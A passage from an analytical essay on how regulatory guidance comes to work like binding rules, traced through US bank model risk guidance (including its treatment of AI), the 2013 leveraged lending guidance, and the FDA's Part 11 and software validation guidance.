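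In the 2026 definition, the agencies added the requirement that a model be "complex" and removed "mathematical" from the list of theories that can make something a model. They also expressly excluded simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. A flat $10,000 limit is therefore not a model, and neither is a collection of 60 such limits if nobody used statistics to choose them.

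The classification is less clear if the bank chose the $10,000 limit by analysing past transactions and finding the limit that would have caught 95% of the suspicious ones. The rule's design would then be based on statistical theory, so the exclusion might not apply. The rule would probably still fall outside the definition because it is simple and estimates nothing, but the analysis that produced the limit might be a model. A program that uses a customer's history and location to calculate the probability that a transaction is suspicious makes a quantitative estimate, so it would normally be a model under all three texts.

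### Repeal or keep

By the time the agencies rewrote SR 11-7, the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, had called for its repeal and won some Republican support. Senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. They wanted supervisors and auditors to treat models consistently.

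The costs described in the 2021 letter are the obvious argument for repeal. If examiners will apply a broad text to every system that matters, even after a clarification, withdrawing the text may be the only way to change their habits. The argument for keeping it is that without guidance, examiners would still ask about models and could still criticise unsafe practices, but each might judge the answers differently. Bankers complained in 2021 that examiners were inconsistent even when they all worked from the same document.

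The model risk executives know more than a lobby group about what validation finds, but they also benefit from guidance that tells banks to employ independent critics with real influence. It strengthens their case when they ask for staff or want to stop a model. That does not mean they were wrong, but their employers may reasonably have wanted a second opinion.

### The replacement of April 2026

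On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced both the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Like the 2011 guidance, it came out in final form without a public comment period.

The new guidance keeps much of the substance of the 2011 text. The agencies still recommend effective challenge and the same three parts of validation. They also still warn that "using a model beyond its intended purpose introduces additional uncertainty and risk," and say it is sound practice to consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations. But they mostly describe good practice, whereas the 2011 text told banks what they should do. For example, they now call keeping an inventory "common industry practice", and they set no frequency for validation.

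The agencies also explained how a bank can decide which models need the most attention. How *material* a model is depends on its *exposure*, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on its output, and its *purpose*, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it more important. This would have helped the bankers of 2021, who often could not tell how much work a system needed. It might not have helped them much with anti-money-laundering systems, though, because the agencies generally regard models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier.

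The guidance is now "expected to be most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell think the figure comes from the OCC, which handles banks below that size in its community bank division. But a smaller bank may still be covered if it uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking, and the OCC's bulletin describes the guidance as applicable to all community banks, subject to those limitations.

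The biggest change was to the consequences of ignoring the guidance. The agencies promised that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance contained no such promise, and in 2021 the agencies had only called it nonbinding. In a footnote, they cite their 2021 rule on the role of guidance and say they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

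The footnote was probably necessary, since an agency cannot promise to ignore a bank that is about to fail because of a bad model. It also lets examiners raise many of the same points as before. They can no longer criticise a bank for having no validation reports, but they can criticise it for relying on a dangerous model that nobody checked. This is an improvement if examiners have to identify the danger first, but little will change for the bank if they come to treat missing reports as a sign of an unsafe practice.

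The consultancy KPMG has already advised banks not to treat either the $30 billion threshold or the exclusion of some AI systems as categorical, citing words such as "typically" and "generally" in the text. This is a fair reading of the document, but KPMG also sells advice on risk management, and the bankers' letter had named consultants as one reason the old guidance spread so far.

### Generative AI outside the guidance

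The 2026 guidance still covers conventional machine learning but excludes *generative* AI, which produces text and other content, and *agentic* AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for any system outside the guidance.

The exclusion was a deliberate attempt to prevent scope drift. Without it, examiners would probably have applied the guidance to chatbots, as they had applied its predecessor to sanctions lists. Parts of the guidance would have fitted chatbots badly. For example, outcomes analysis compares a forecast with what happened, but a summary of a customer's complaint often has no single correct outcome to compare it with.

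The American Banker article agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models had created uncertainty and slowed their careful use. Its objection is that the agencies took away one framework without providing another. Several AI agents may work together in one business process, each using the output of the one before, so that an early mistake spreads through the rest. The old guidance dealt with models one at a time, each with a named owner and an independent validator. (In fact it also told banks to manage the combined risk of all their models, but it had little to say about software that acts on its own.)

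The article also cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress and found that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The article concludes from this that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation" whatever its label. That conclusion is too strong, because the Congressional Review Act, like the Administrative Procedure Act, defines "rule" broadly enough to include documents that do not bind anyone.

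The article was right, however, that examiners would keep asking about AI. By June 2026 they had begun to do so in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report. In September the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), so these materials may affect more banks than the federal exclusion does. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. By October regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up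 AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

Some people thought examiners did not need a new document. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that they already had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. That may be true, but the bankers' experience with SR 11-7 shows what can happen when each examiner decides how an existing tool applies to a new system.

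In April the OCC wrote that the federal agencies planned to issue a public request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Their 2021 request on AI was separate and predated the current generation of chatbots.

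The OCC did not wait for it. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its own examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following an executive order. According to a footnote, the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already deals with the others. The agencies had excluded generative and agentic systems from that guidance less than seven months earlier.

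The framework brings back some of the old principles in "Model Risk Management Extensions", one of its sixteen components. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC suggests that certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring AI systems, with changes for systems whose output varies or whose suppliers keep updating them. This extension is more careful than the one to anti-money-laundering software because the OCC wrote down what might need to change.

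The framework also differs from the April guidance in classifying systems mainly by the harm they could do, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people oversee them. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The $10,000 cash rule is not a model under the April definition and would not become one if the bank let it freeze accounts automatically, but by the framework's reasoning that change would make it much riskier.

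The OCC also tried to prevent force drift. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against the framework, and that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards. Nine days later, Morrison Foerster repeated the disclaimer to clients and pointed out that the framework gives "insight into the considerations OCC examiners may apply". A bank that knows what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers, and the framework's list of sixteen components is easy to turn into a checklist. It is not yet known whether banks are doing this.

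## The leveraged lending guidance of 2013

A single number caused the trouble with the leveraged lending guidance, unlike the model risk guidance, whose broad definition let examiners apply it to almost anything. A leveraged loan is a large loan, often made to pay for a takeover or buyout, to a company that has a lot of debt relative to its earnings. The borrower has little cash to spare if business goes badly. The bank that arranges the loan often sells much of it to other investors.

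In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2001 guidance on leveraged lending. The OCC told banks that leveraged credit had grown tremendously since 2001, and that many banks had been left with large pipelines of risky commitments (loans they had promised to make but had not yet sold) when buyers lost interest. The agencies warned in the Federal Register (2013) that such a pipeline could threaten the survival of an unprepared bank. They also wanted to stop banks from spreading risk through the financial system by selling poor-quality loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*.

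### Six times earnings

The agencies measured debt against EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough guide to how much cash a business produces in a year. They wrote that debt of more than six times EBITDA, after any planned asset sales, "raises concerns for most industries". They did not forbid such loans, and "most industries" implied that some companies could safely carry more debt.

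GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) describes a second test of repayment. The agencies took a borrower's ability to repay at least half its total debt within five to seven years as evidence that it could afford the loan.

The agencies left each bank to write its own definition of a leveraged loan, but listed features that such definitions often share, including total debt above four times EBITDA. The law firm Hogan Lovells told clients that the agencies had not defined the term, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Hogan Lovells discusses U.S. Regulators' Continued Focus on Leveraged Lending* (2015). Yet an official at the FDIC, one of the agencies, said in Banker & Tradesman's *Feds Update Leveraged Lending Guidance* that the new guidance did provide a definition, unlike the 2001 version, even though it only listed common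 features.

### Two loans, $20 million apart

Suppose a company has an annual EBITDA of $100 million. One proposed loan would bring its total debt to $590 million, or 5.9 times EBITDA. A slightly larger loan would bring it to $610 million, or 6.1 times. Both totals are well above four times EBITDA, so most banks would call either loan leveraged, but only the larger loan exceeds the threshold of six.

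The difference in risk is small. At a hypothetical interest rate of 9%, the company would pay $53.1 million in interest in the first year with the smaller loan and $54.9 million with the larger one. The extra $1.8 million is less than 2% of its EBITDA.

| | Smaller loan | Larger loan |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $590m | $610m |
| Debt ÷ EBITDA | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| First-year interest at 9% | $53.1m | $54.9m |
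| Cash left after $20m for taxes and investment | $26.9m | $25.1m |
| Share of debt repaid in seven years | about 42% | about 38% |

Even if the company put all its spare cash into repayment, including the interest it saved as the debt shrank, it would miss the 50% mark with either loan (last row). A bank that looked only at the six-times figure might therefore approve the smaller loan without noticing that the company could not repay it fast enough.

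The company could also get the larger loan under the threshold without becoming much safer. If its bankers forecast an EBITDA of $102 million instead of $100 million, the ratio falls to 5.98. If it plans to sell an unused warehouse for $20 million and use the money to pay off debt, the ratio falls to 5.9. Either the forecast or the plan might be honest. But reasonable people can easily disagree about a forecast by more than two per cent, so the ratio works better as a reason to look closely at both loans than as a way to choose between them.

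### How banks came to treat the figure as a limit

Banks sometimes treated the specific figures in the guidance as "bright line" tests, according to the law firm White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*. They had good reason to, because the fee on one buyout is seldom worth a dispute over the whole bank's rating. If a loan was rated "non-pass" (below a satisfactory grade) for not meeting the guidance's standards, the bank that made it risked criticism from examiners and possibly a lower examination rating for unsafe lending, even if it planned to sell the whole loan.

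Some banks were slow to follow the guidance. The LSTA, the trade association for the corporate loan market, recalled in 2018 that bankers decided only in 2014, after some "publicized punishments", that they should probably conform more strictly.

In November of that year the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions. They said they would consider six times EBITDA alongside a loan's other features rather than use it as a bright line, as Mondaq's *Update on Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2014) reported. They gave the same answer about the repayment yardstick.

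*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018), which began as a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had issued "important clarifications". Regulated banks' share of new term loans to low-rated borrowers did not fall noticeably until after the November 2014 answers.

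The banks cut back after the agencies had told them in writing that the figure was not a limit. Bankers may have paid more attention to the punishments than to the reassurance. Or the answers, by repeating the agencies' other expectations, may have shown that the agencies were serious about the guidance as a whole. The punishments and the answers came too close together to separate their effects. But the six-times sentence had been in print for more than a year and a half by then, so the wording alone cannot explain the change. This fits Parrillo's account, in which the pressure comes from the examination relationship. A general fall in companies' demand for loans would be a poor explanation, because it should have affected less closely supervised lenders too.

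### Where the lending went

Kim and colleagues also found that leveraged lending moved to *nonbanks*, lenders that do not take deposits and that bank examiners do not supervise. Nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their own leveraged lending. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks.

Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks indirectly. A bank that turned down the $610 million loan could instead lend to a fund that made it. The bank would probably be safer that way, since the fund's investors would lose money first, but it would know less about the company whose earnings both loans depended on.

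The guidance was only one reason that lending by such funds, known as *private credit*, grew. White & Case list several others, including low interest rates, which led investors to seek higher returns, and the growth of private equity firms that needed loans for buyouts. Borrowers also liked that they could deal with one or a few lenders and didn't need a credit rating.

Capital rules also gave banks a reason to lend to private credit funds instead of directly to companies. When a bank works out how much capital it needs, it generally has to count the full amount of a loan to a company. It may count as little as 20% of a loan to a private credit fund if the loan is structured in a certain way. Banks would have had this incentive even if the agencies had never mentioned six times EBITDA.

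Federal Reserve staff have concluded that the guidance "likely contributed" to banks' loss of market share in corporate loans, especially the riskiest ones. That seems about right. The timing in the New York research is good evidence that the guidance had an effect in the years just after 2014, but it doesn't establish how much of the later growth of private credit would have happened anyway.

### The regulators' case

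The regulators had reasonable grounds for publishing a number. In 2001 they had gone without a definition, assuming that, in the FDIC official's words, "you know it when you see it", and lending standards then slipped. A bank that plans to sell a loan also has less reason to worry about whether the borrower can repay, so its own judgement is a weaker safeguard than usual. A banker who thinks a buyout is too risky may still finance it because a rival otherwise will. If every large bank expects examiners to object above the same figure, they can all refuse loans above it without losing the business to each other.

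Large banks did hold back, and some officials later thought this had worked. In 2018 Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, said that banks had "really kind of stayed on the rails" in leveraged lending. American Banker's *6 policy responses to leveraged lending fears* reported the remark a year later, when people mostly attributed the increased risk to nonbanks. Banks hold insured deposits, while many private credit funds use money that investors have agreed not to withdraw for years, so a bad loan may do less damage in a fund. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has often criticised rules that push lending out of banks, but even she said in May 2026 that some nonbank lending was riskier and better kept outside regulated banks. On this view, the guidance should have moved some lending to nonbanks.

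Others doubt that the risk really left. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, has pointed out that some nonbank lenders are themselves highly indebted and deeply connected to banks, according to Banking Dive. Bank lending to private credit has grown over the past decade, according to Boston Fed research, though information about the market is limited (Volkova (2026), in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). In October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that officials needed more information (Volkova (2026), in *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

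Settling the argument would require comparing the losses banks avoided by turning down loans with the losses they may yet suffer on their loans to funds. A severe recession would probably provide more evidence than the calmer years have.

### What the GAO decided in 2017

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and the GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast way to overturn it. The three agencies had not sent the guidance because they did not consider it a rule. They argued that it only explained how they would use their discretion and set no legally binding standards.

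The GAO answered on 19 October 2017 and agreed with much of this. It called the guidance a "general statement of policy" that did not establish a "binding norm" or determine the result of any examination. To act against a bank, the agencies would still have to find separately that the bank had done something unsafe or unsound.

But the GAO also concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Act's broad definition, which had also included the model risk guidance. Two of the Act's sponsors had said in 1996 that it covered general statements of policy. The agencies should therefore have sent the guidance to Congress.

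The GAO found that the guidance was not legally binding, though its decision is easy to misread as a finding that it was. The GAO did not investigate whether examiners enforced the six-times figure in practice, and it mentioned the figure only in a footnote. The decision is therefore weak evidence of force drift, although critics of the guidance have often cited it.

The GAO opinion also had little immediate effect. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO Issues Opinions on Applicability of Congressional Review Act to Two Guidance* explained that the guidance remained in place unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Such a resolution would have ended the guidance at once and barred the agencies from issuing anything "substantially the same", but it was unclear whether the Senate would use the fast procedure against a document already four years old. The agencies never submitted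 the guidance to Congress.

In 2018 the agencies promised, in a joint statement on guidance in general, that examiners would not criticise banks for a "violation" of guidance. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had already told the Senate that the leveraged lending guidance was not a regulation, according to Mondaq. But in November 2025 members of the House Financial Services Committee complained that examiners had kept enforcing it. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) reported that they also called it an ineffective way to manage the risks of truly highly leveraged loans. The committee members were not neutral, since they wanted the guidance withdrawn, but bankers had made a similar complaint about how examiners used the model risk guidance.

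### Two agencies withdraw

On 5 December 2025 the OCC (2025) and the FDIC withdrew the guidance and the 2014 answers. They said both were "overly restrictive" and had pushed leveraged lending to nonbanks, beyond the reach of bank regulators. They added that the guidance was too broad and covered even some loans to financially strong companies, which the agencies had never intended. The guidance had therefore drifted in scope as well as in force. The agencies also cited the GAO's decision and the failure to send the guidance to Congress.

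In its place they listed eight general principles with no figures for debt or repayment. Each bank should decide what counts as a leveraged loan and consider whether a borrower can reduce its debt "over a reasonable period". A bank considering the $610 million loan now has to make its own case for it. That is closer to what the agencies said they wanted in 2014, but a cautious loan officer has less to cite when colleagues want the fee. The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), a bulletin to banks, said examiners would still review lending standards and risk ratings, so they could object to the same loan on general grounds.

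The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal. After Bowman's speech in May 2026, White & Case wrote that the Fed had still not announced a decision, but doubted that its examiners now treated the guidance as binding. In July the Fed's web page for the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013) still had no notice of withdrawal, although it had been updated with a June 2025 notice about removing reputational risk from bank examinations. The six-times sentence therefore still formally applied to state-chartered banks supervised by the Fed, but no longer to national banks.

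White & Case also doubted how much lending banks would win back. Private credit funds were well established by then, and most of their advantages had nothing to do with the guidance. The agencies' March 2026 proposal to lower capital requirements for some corporate loans may matter more, though mainly for loans to companies that are safer than the typical buyout borrower.

The OCC and the FDIC promised that any new guidance on leveraged lending would go through public notice and comment. This might help them define its scope better, but the agencies had also asked for public comments on the 2013 guidance, from March to June 2012, and banks still came to treat the six-times figure as a limit.

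## FDA rules on electronic records and software validation

In both banking cases, advice came to work like a rule. Drug and device makers had trouble with an actual rule, Part 11, which the FDA issued in March 1997 so that companies could keep electronic records instead of paper ones. Officials and companies read it so broadly that the agency issued non-binding guidance in 2003 to narrow it. A guidance document on testing the software that runs factories has a similar and overlapping history.

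### What Part 11 required

FDA regulations require companies to keep many records, such as the test results for a batch of medicine. The agency calls these requirements *predicate rules*. *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), available online in the government's eCFR, sets the conditions under which the agency will trust an electronic record as much as a paper one. Companies must validate their systems to ensure that the systems are accurate and can reveal altered records. The systems must also keep an *audit trail*, a time-stamped log of entries, changes and deletions. Electronic signatures that don't use biometrics need at least two components, such as an identification code and a password.

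These controls make sense for a laboratory computer, where someone could change a failed test to a pass without leaving a trace. But the FDA defined an electronic record as almost any digital information that a computer creates, changes or stores. Suppose an employee types a cleaning procedure on a word processor, prints it and signs the printout. If a predicate rule requires the procedure, one could argue that the file is an electronic record, so the word processor needs validation and an audit trail even if everyone in the factory uses the paper copy. Another clause of Part 11 supports the opposite reading, because it concerns the use of electronic records "in lieu of paper records".

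### How its reach grew

The FDA explained Part 11 piece by piece. By 2003 it had published an enforcement policy and at least five draft guidance documents, and its officials had spoken about the rule at many conferences. *The End of the 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion?* (2003), an article in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, called the officials' remarks "podium policy" and complained that the agency's interpretation had gradually become unnecessarily extreme. In one draft, for example, the FDA suggested that companies should convert their original records into another format to suit the agency's own computers, which the article considered far beyond both the letter and the original spirit of the regulation.

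In February 2003 the FDA acknowledged, in a draft of its new guidance, that people might have mistaken some staff statements for official policy. The Society of Quality Assurance, a professional body for quality staff, asked the agency in its *Comments to FDA's Draft Guidance to Industry* (2003) to delete the sentence because it seemed to criticize the agency's own personnel. The final guidance does not contain the sentence.

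The magazine put more of the blame on drug companies. The FDA had assumed that they already followed ordinary good practice in developing software, and most did not. Because they didn't understand the basics, they wanted the agency to tell them exactly what to do, which it had neither the staff nor the expertise to do well. They also trusted their software too much. One company had used the same laboratory system for nearly 20 years and defended it confidently when the FDA questioned its validation. When the company checked, it found a design flaw in how the software rounded numbers, which cast doubt on years of test results. This is only one case, and the company is unnamed, but the demand for validation did uncover a serious fault, and the bankers of 2021 could not recall an example of that.

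### The correction of August 2003

The FDA withdrew the five drafts and the enforcement policy in February 2003. In August it issued final guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), in which it promised to interpret the scope of Part 11 narrowly. Part 11 would generally not apply if a company used a computer to make its records but printed them and relied on the paper copies. If the company printed them but still worked from the screen, the agency might apply Part 11 to the electronic version. Part 11 did not cover records that no predicate rule required, unless the company submitted them to the FDA.

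For the records that remained, the agency announced *enforcement discretion*, meaning it would leave certain requirements in the regulation but not act against companies that broke them. This covered the requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. For systems already running before August 1997, it covered every Part 11 requirement, as long as the systems met the predicate rules and the company could show they were fit for use. The FDA still enforced the rest of the rule, including its limits on who could use a system and its requirements for electronic signatures.

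It also advised companies to decide how much validation a system needed by considering its possible effect on product quality, safety and the integrity of records. Its example was a word processor used only to write standard operating procedures, for which validation "would not be important". The agency did not explain why, but probably because whoever reviews and signs a procedure can see a mistake on the page. Nobody could have seen the rounding error by looking at a printed test result. The Society of Quality Assurance made much the same distinction, accepting that word processors might not need Part 11 controls but wanting audit trails on laboratory systems that process a lot of data before printing anything.

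The Society admitted that people might have "over-interpreted" Part 11. Its members' work included enforcing such controls, so the admission is worth taking seriously. But the Society also thought the FDA had "backed off too far". For instance, it saw no reason to trust a system more because the system was old. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe reported that some companies were already citing the February draft to avoid validating systems that the predicate rules clearly covered.

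The Society also asked how a document that only makes recommendations could appear to have more authority than a regulation. The FDA partly answered this in its announcement of the final guidance, FDA's *Guidance for Industry on "Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures"* (2003). The new interpretation would apply wherever it differed from the one in the preamble to Part 11. A preamble is the explanation that an agency publishes with a rule, so the FDA was replacing its earlier commentary without changing the rule. A company that switched off its audit trails would still be violating Part 11 and relying on the agency's promise not to act on the violation.

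### The rewriting that never came

Enforcement discretion was meant to be temporary. The FDA wrote in the guidance that it expected to start revising Part 11, but in the announcement a few days later it said only that it "may" do so. The Society of Quality Assurance had asked in April how long the re-examination would last.

FDAnews' *Part 11 Revision Not Likely Until 2007* (2006) quoted a consultant who had just spoken to FDA officials. She said the agency's team had finished drafting a revised regulation, but its lawyers sent it back because it did not meet their requirements. In October 2006, Joe Famulare, a senior compliance official, told a conference that "Part 11 is coming."

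Twenty years later it has not come. The clauses on validation and audit trails in the eCFR's text of 6 August 2026 are the ones the FDA issued in 1997. The agency has amended Part 11 several times, mostly to exempt records required under particular food regulations. It also changed where companies should send a certificate about their electronic signatures. These amendments did not fix the rule for the drug and device makers who had complained about it.

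This is layering, as with the banking agencies' 2021 statement on money-laundering systems, but here the added guidance has been in place for 23 years. The FDA could issue guidance in months, and that guidance gave most companies what they wanted. Both probably made the harder job of changing the regulation less urgent.

### Software that runs the factory

In January 2002, during the argument over Part 11, the FDA published *General Principles of Software Validation*. Most of it applied both to software inside medical devices and to software used to make them. Section 6 covered only the second kind, which includes the software in robots and sterilisation controllers, and the databases in which companies log complaints. Device makers had been legally required to validate such software since 1978, and the section advised them on how to do it.

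The FDA's advice already told companies to match their validation effort to the risk. An automated milling machine might need very little testing if the company fully checked every part the machine made, while the controller for a sterilisation cycle might need a great deal. A company that used only some features of a program had to validate only those.

But the section also said the company "should have" documents setting out its requirements, the validation protocol, the acceptance criteria, the test cases with their results, and a summary. The FDA did not say that a low-risk program could omit any of them. An inspector or in-house auditor can check in minutes whether the five documents exist, but needs to understand the factory to judge whether the effort matched the risk.

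Section 6 also named word processors and spreadsheets among the programs "subject to the requirement for software validation" when a company used them to run its quality system, although the validation method could vary widely. Nineteen months later, the FDA used a word processor as its example of software that did not need validating. The two statements do not conflict legally, because the first was about the device regulation and the second was about Part 11. But in 2003 the FDA also referred readers to the 2002 document for more advice on validation, and a quality manager who followed that reference would have found word processors listed among the software that required it.

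The FDA also wrote in section 6 that validation should demonstrate that a system met all Part 11 requirements. This sentence did more to undermine the 2003 correction. After August 2003 the agency no longer enforced several of those requirements, but it left the sentence in place until it replaced the section in 2025.

The document did offer some evidence that validation mattered. The FDA had analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7%, to software failures. In 192 of those cases, someone had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release. This is a good reason to retest a heart monitor's software after an update, but a much weaker reason to validate the spreadsheet a factory uses to track its repairs, since the defects were apparently in software that companies had already distributed.

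### Intended use, risk, activity and record

The FDA published a draft replacement for section 6 in September 2022 and the final version in September 2025. It reissued the text in February 2026, the day after its revised quality regulation for devices took effect. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends four steps.

The company first identifies the *intended use* of each feature of the software. If it uses a program only for general business, such as email or accounting, the duty to validate does not apply. A single program can have several uses. In one FDA example, staff type the time and temperature of a curing process into a spreadsheet. The company may only need to assess the supplier and install the program properly. If someone adds a formula that uses those readings to monitor whether the process is working, the formula may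 need its own validation.

Next, the company asks what would happen if the feature failed. It has a *high process risk* if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. "Foreseeably" is broader than "probably". A power cut may be unlikely on any given day, but a company can foresee one during a factory's life. The risk also depends on whether a person checks the result. Software that orders materials is not high-risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but it becomes high-risk if the software does that check too.

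The third step is to choose an *assurance activity* that suits the risk. For a high-risk feature, this may be scripted testing, in which the tester follows written test cases. For other features, an experienced tester can explore the program freely or guess where it will break. The company can also count work the supplier has already done. These are suggestions, and the FDA notes that unscripted testing may sometimes work better even for a high-risk feature.

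Finally, the company *records* the intended use, the risk, the tests, any problems, its conclusion, and who did the work and when. The FDA says the record need not contain more evidence than necessary, and recommends using the software's own logs instead of paper copies and screenshots.

An appendix applies the steps to a program for managing *nonconformances*, cases where a product or process fails to meet its specification. The company bought the program from a supplier and has already assessed the supplier's development methods and security. It then considers three functions separately.

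| Function | What happens if it fails | High process risk? | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a record of the problem and assigns it to someone | The paperwork is late, but staff still separate and label the faulty product | No | Exploratory, with broad objectives |
| Captures electronic signatures | The company may break rules on signatures, but safety does not suffer | No | Scenarios tried out with users |
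| Asks whether to correct or remove a product that has already left the company's control | A necessary correction or removal may not begin | Yes | Detailed script, with repeated tests in various scenarios |

A company that treated the whole program as one system might have written a detailed test script for each of the three functions. Under the new approach, it writes one only for the function that could leave a dangerous product with patients. The first function is low-risk only because staff have other ways to contain the faulty product, so the company would have to reassess the risk if it later relied on the software alone.

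Paperwork falls less than testing does. The company in the example still records seven items for the first function and six for the second, compared with nine for the third. In another of the FDA's examples, a company needs no further testing of a program's help menu, but it still documents the menu's intended use, the result of the risk analysis, a conclusion, and who made the assessment and when. Each entry could be a single line, or the record could become a form with a box for every item, which is roughly what happened to the list in section 6.

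The guidance does not mention the word processor example from 2003. A word processor that a company uses to write its quality system procedures probably counts as low-risk supporting software, so assessing the supplier and installing the program correctly should be enough.

### How much of the paperwork was unnecessary

People who sell validation software often say that companies document far too much, but there is little better evidence for this. In 2003 the FDA wrote that some broad interpretations of Part 11 could lead to unnecessary controls and costs without any added benefit to public health, and the Society of Quality Assurance partly agreed. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe said the FDA had "grossly underestimated" what the rule would cost, but none of these sources gave a figure.

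To prepare the new guidance, the FDA visited factories, worked with an industry consortium and compared device makers with car and electronics companies. It reported only that manufacturers had asked for greater clarity and for a more "iterative, agile" approach to validation. Its advice against taking screenshots or duplicating results the software already stores suggests that officials had seen companies do both.

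Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, by contrast, reported that inspectors criticised companies for failing to review their code or to trace requirements through to tests. Companies often regarded this as nitpicking, but the magazine considered such work a basic part of good practice. Companies may be documenting too much and checking too little. A company can have signed test scripts for its word processor and still never check how its laboratory system rounds numbers. The strongest argument against over-documentation is probably that it takes skilled people away from such checks, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

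Manufacturers' confusion about Part 11 is easier to document than waste. At an October 2022 webinar, transcribed in FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2022), an official said that manufacturers were still confused about Part 11 "despite existing guidance". In 2026 the agency repeated the point and again referred them to the 2003 guidance.

### Why the old habits lasted

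Companies had good legal reason to be cautious. An FDA policy adviser explained at the webinar that companies had two separate duties to validate software. The agency was not enforcing the one in Part 11, but it was enforcing the one in the device regulation, and many systems came under both. A company could work out which duty applied to each system, or it could validate everything and avoid the question.

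The FDA's advice to keep digital records makes confusion over Part 11 harder to avoid. Part 11 generally applies to a document if a company keeps it electronically and needs it as evidence that it validated its software. A company that gives up paper to save effort therefore brings more of its records under Part 11.

A company had to satisfy whichever inspector arrived. By 2006, according to FDAnews, some companies were designing risk assessments that they could easily explain to inspectors, while others were waiting for the FDA to say what it expected. At the 2022 webinar, an official said the agency would train its investigators on the new approach once the guidance was final, which took another three years. A company that cut its paperwork in the meantime risked meeting an inspector who expected the five documents. Excessive testing carried no such risk, since inspectors have little reason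 to criticise it.

In-house quality staff had their own reasons to resist. The Society of Quality Assurance welcomed the FDA's expectation that old systems should be "fit for use" but preferred the word "validation". Some of the habits came from manufacturing, where equipment and processes are tested in three stages called installation, operational and performance qualification (IQ, OQ and PQ). One person at the webinar asked whether these terms were now out of date. Cisco Vicenty, who ran the FDA programme behind the draft, replied that the agency had never said they were necessary for software, and that this position dated from the original validation guidance. Another participant worried that unscripted testing would violate the device regulation, which required validation "according to an established protocol". Vicenty said that there was a lot of flexibility in what counted as a protocol.

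The evidence about consultants and suppliers is weaker. They earn money from validation, and a complicated rule brings them more work. But in 2006 FDAnews quoted one consultant who said she was disappointed by the delay to the revised rule and another who hoped to see it early the next year. Ty Mew, the president of Ofni Systems, which sells validation software and services, warned that without direction from the FDA, splinter groups might define their own standards and companies would spend more trying to meet them. Private guides filled part of the gap, with the FDA's approval. In 2003 the agency referred readers to GAMP 4, an industry manual on automated systems, and in 2026 to its successor, GAMP 5.

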